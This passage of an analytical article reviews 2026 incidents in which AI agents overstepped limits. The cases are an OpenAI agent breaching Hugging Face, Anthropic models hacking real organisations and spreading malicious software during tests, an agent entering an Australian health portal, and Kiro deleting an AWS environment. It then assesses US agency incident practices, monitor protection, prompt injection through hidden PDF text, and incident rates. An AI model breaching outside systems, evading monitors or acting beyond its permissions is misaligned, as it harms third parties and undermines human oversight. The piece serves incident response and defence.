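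Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected systems, replaced the compromised credentials and improved its detection. When OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, it was still pausing some work on its models and delaying the release of one called Astra. OpenAI concluded, among other things, that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks should be independent of each other. If one program both restricts an agent's network access and reports violations, an agent that gets past it may also escape notice.

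### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

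This case differs from an ordinary agent exceeding its permissions because the evaluators made a mistake. A hacking test may properly instruct an agent to break into a practice target. If the set-up also lets the agent reach real companies, an instruction to stay within scope is weak protection, because the agent may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. A sandbox with no route to outside systems could have prevented the breaches. So could a gateway that allowed connections only to the practice targets, if the evaluators had checked before each run that it blocked everything else.

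A gateway could also have limited the harm by labelling outgoing traffic with the evaluator's name and an emergency contact. Unlike an ID that the agent presents, this label wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A company that noticed odd requests could then have called Anthropic. The label wouldn't have helped with traffic that bypassed the gateway, or with software that strangers had already downloaded. Withdrawing such software prevents new installations but doesn't clean the 15 systems.

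Complete logs of the test runs would have documented the breaches, and could have limited them if someone had read the logs promptly. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, between 91 and 120 days before the public disclosure. The affected organisations may have waited less time than that if Anthropic notified them before it told the public.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These pauses remove the immediate danger, but making the next set-up correct would take something like a required test of the network limits before every run.

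### Eighty-four days in Australia

In the remaining case, an AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) puts the delay in notifying Australia at 84 days. It is an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, a company that sells security products.

The remedy for a delay this long depends on when the agent's operator recognised the access. If it did so on the first day and told nobody, a duty to notify would have helped, but better logs would have made little difference. If it did so only on day 83, it needed better monitoring, and a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would barely have shortened the delay.

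Which control could have prevented the access depends on how the agent got in. If it used a person's login, requiring new proof that the person was present might have stopped it. If the portal had left something open to anyone, no identity check on the agent would have helped, and the portal itself needed fixing. In either case, narrow permissions could have limited what the agent saw. For health records, logs can do little more than document the harm, because disclosure can't be undone.

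Evidence can also disappear during the delay. If a portal's operator keeps detailed logs for 60 days, its own record of the first day will be gone when the notice arrives on day 84, and it will have to rely on whatever the agent's operator chooses to hand over. A stolen password might still work by then, although a stolen five-minute token would have expired long before.

The figures for the four cases measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

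| Case | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Length of the disruption | 13 hours |
| Hugging Face | End of the attack to Hugging Face's public disclosure | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | Public disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 4 days |
| Hugging Face | End of the attack to OpenAI's technical report | 44 days |
| Anthropic | Earliest evaluation to public disclosure | 91 to 120 days |
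| Australian portal | Delay in notification, according to Parnes | 84 days |

Hugging Face acted quickly partly because it detected the intruder itself. An affected party that has to wait for the agent's operator to alert it depends on that operator's monitoring and its willingness to disclose an embarrassing incident.

### The October 2026 practices

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, responded to this kind of incident on 16 October with ten voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary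 SI incident practices*.

The table lists the practices and some of their steps on identity, permissions and records. The steps for practices 3 to 9 come from National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Examples of recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Keep communication between agents to intended channels; test the controls before use |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of the organisation and staff | Run drills; create a channel for reports from affected outsiders |
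| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, host computer and network; place decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; expect a model's output to contain attacks on the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, including tool calls that the controls refused |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials they accessed |
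| Recover | 7. Checking containment | Confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those that were not the final target |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

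Several of these steps closely fit the July attack. Practice 1 addresses supposedly isolated agents that exchange messages. Practice 8 covers outsiders whose credentials agents used on the way to Hugging Face, at least if the agents also entered those outsiders' systems. Records of refused tool calls are worth keeping because an agent that is repeatedly denied access may soon find a way to get it.

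One way to carry out practice 7 is to replay the agent's steps and see whether the new controls stop it. This is a sensible minimum, but an agent may take a different path next time, which the controls could miss. The agencies also warn that recovery during training should not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make it harder to detect. OpenAI researchers attributed the Hugging Face attack to training that had rewarded such behaviour, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*.

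Under the agencies' definition, an SI control incident requires an agent to take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The agent must also compromise explicit or implicit policies or controls that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

The definition clearly covers the Hugging Face attack. Kiro is borderline because its permissions allowed the deletion and the engineers had let it make changes. It would count only if deleting the environment went against an implicit limit on the task and AWS considered the action significant. The Anthropic evaluations may be mixed. The agencies' list of possible control incidents includes exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration that people introduced by mistake, but an agent that attacked what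 its instructions identified as the target was arguably following them.

Prompt injection falls outside the definition of a control incident because an adversary gave the instruction. An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, since the first term means that the AI system is the source and the second that a system or its information is the target.

The exclusion makes sense for studying what agents do of their own accord, but it is less convenient for someone handling a live incident. The Arabic article relays this objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, an identity-security vendor that sponsored the original piece. Investigators usually don't know an agent's intention when an incident occurs, the expert says. They have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions.

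That objection is slightly mistaken, because the definition depends on where an instruction came from, not on what the agent intended. But finding the source may require a copy of everything the agent read. If a procurement agent emails competing quotes to a stranger, the company should revoke the agent's token immediately and determine later whether instructions hidden in a PDF as white text caused the leak.

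### Whether the practices forget the victims

The agencies tell operators to create a channel for reports from affected third parties, notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' incident responders. Parnes argues that the practices neglect affected third parties and the identity layer, but the claim about third parties is wrong if taken literally.

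Parnes's criticism is stronger if it concerns whom the practices serve. OpenAI can use them to prepare for an attack by its agents, but they were not written to guide Hugging Face, which had to detect the intruder and replace its credentials before it knew whom to call. Given the stated audience, this is more a limit of scope than an oversight, but it leaves a gap because an affected organisation may have no contract with the operator and no right to its logs. The practices are also voluntary, so they could not have forced anyone to notify Australia in less than 84 days.

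The criticism about identity is partly right. The agencies recommend least privilege, careful credential management and revocation after an incident, and ExecutiveGov reports that they refer to a separate NIST and CISA guide on protecting identity tokens. But none of the ten practices focuses on identity, and an outsider like Hugging Face would most want a way to trace an unknown agent to its operator.

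BeyondTrust's expert reads the same document almost the opposite way and considers identity its strongest part, even though the word rarely appears. Both vendors sell products to people who worry about these problems. They seem to be judging different things, since revoking credentials helps an operator contain its agent, while a traceable identity would help outsiders who encounter it.

BeyondTrust's example of a deployed service shows why the difference matters. OpenCode, which offers a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. It said 1.4 percent of users were affected and the first leak was on 17 October, the day after the practices appeared. Some users reported unauthorised charges, in one case $1,700 in a single night. OpenCode could not revoke the keys. Only the provider that issued a key could do that, at the request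 of an account holder who might not know about the leak.

Spending limits on the keys would have reduced the losses, and short-lived tokens would have given a thief less time to use them. The chair company could prepare by listing every credential its procurement agent can use, who issued it and whom to contact to cancel it. BeyondTrust suggests measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can produce such a list and how quickly it can separate a user's actions from those the agent took in that user's name.

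### Events that nobody counts

Case reports can show that something is possible and, if the records are good, how it happened. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, as two figures from tests illustrate.

| Tests | Runs with incidents, or incidents | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 10 | 122 | About 1 in 12 |
| An AI lab that BeyondTrust's expert cites | 6 | 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |

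The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the British institute deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards to see the models' maximum abilities. Investigators found no resulting harm. The lab's total may include many tests in which an agent had little chance to affect outsiders, and the two organisations may have counted different things as incidents. Neither figure is a failure rate for products on sale. Calculating such a rate from the Kiro outage would require knowing how many changes Kiro made safely.

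Reported cases are also not typical, because people are more likely to notice an outage than an agent reading a file it shouldn't have opened, which leaves every service running. Published reports alone don't show how many incidents went unreported. If five incidents became public in a hypothetical year, the total would be about ten if people noticed and reported half of them, but about a hundred if they noticed and reported one in twenty.

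Companies also usually decide what investigators may see. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many key events took place that week, but this period excludes most of the warning signs that Axios dates to weeks before the breach. OpenAI also updated its own account as it learned more, and Dubach rightly says that this is not a failure as long as each correction is dated.

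Even a full investigation can't prove that a missing control would have worked. A second reviewer might have let Kiro make the deletion, and OpenAI's agents might have found another way into Hugging Face without the shared administrator credential. Researchers can test whether a control works by running the same tasks with and without it.

Records of near misses would provide more cases to learn from, though they would still leave out whatever nobody noticed. Eurasia Review proposes a common format that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment steps and the effects. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists information sharing among its areas for future work.

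An operator could partly estimate how many incidents its alarms miss by checking a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. If reviewers examined 3,000 such runs and found no incident, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all such runs contained an incident they could recognise. The reviewers would need complete records of the sampled runs, including network traffic, and enough time to read them.
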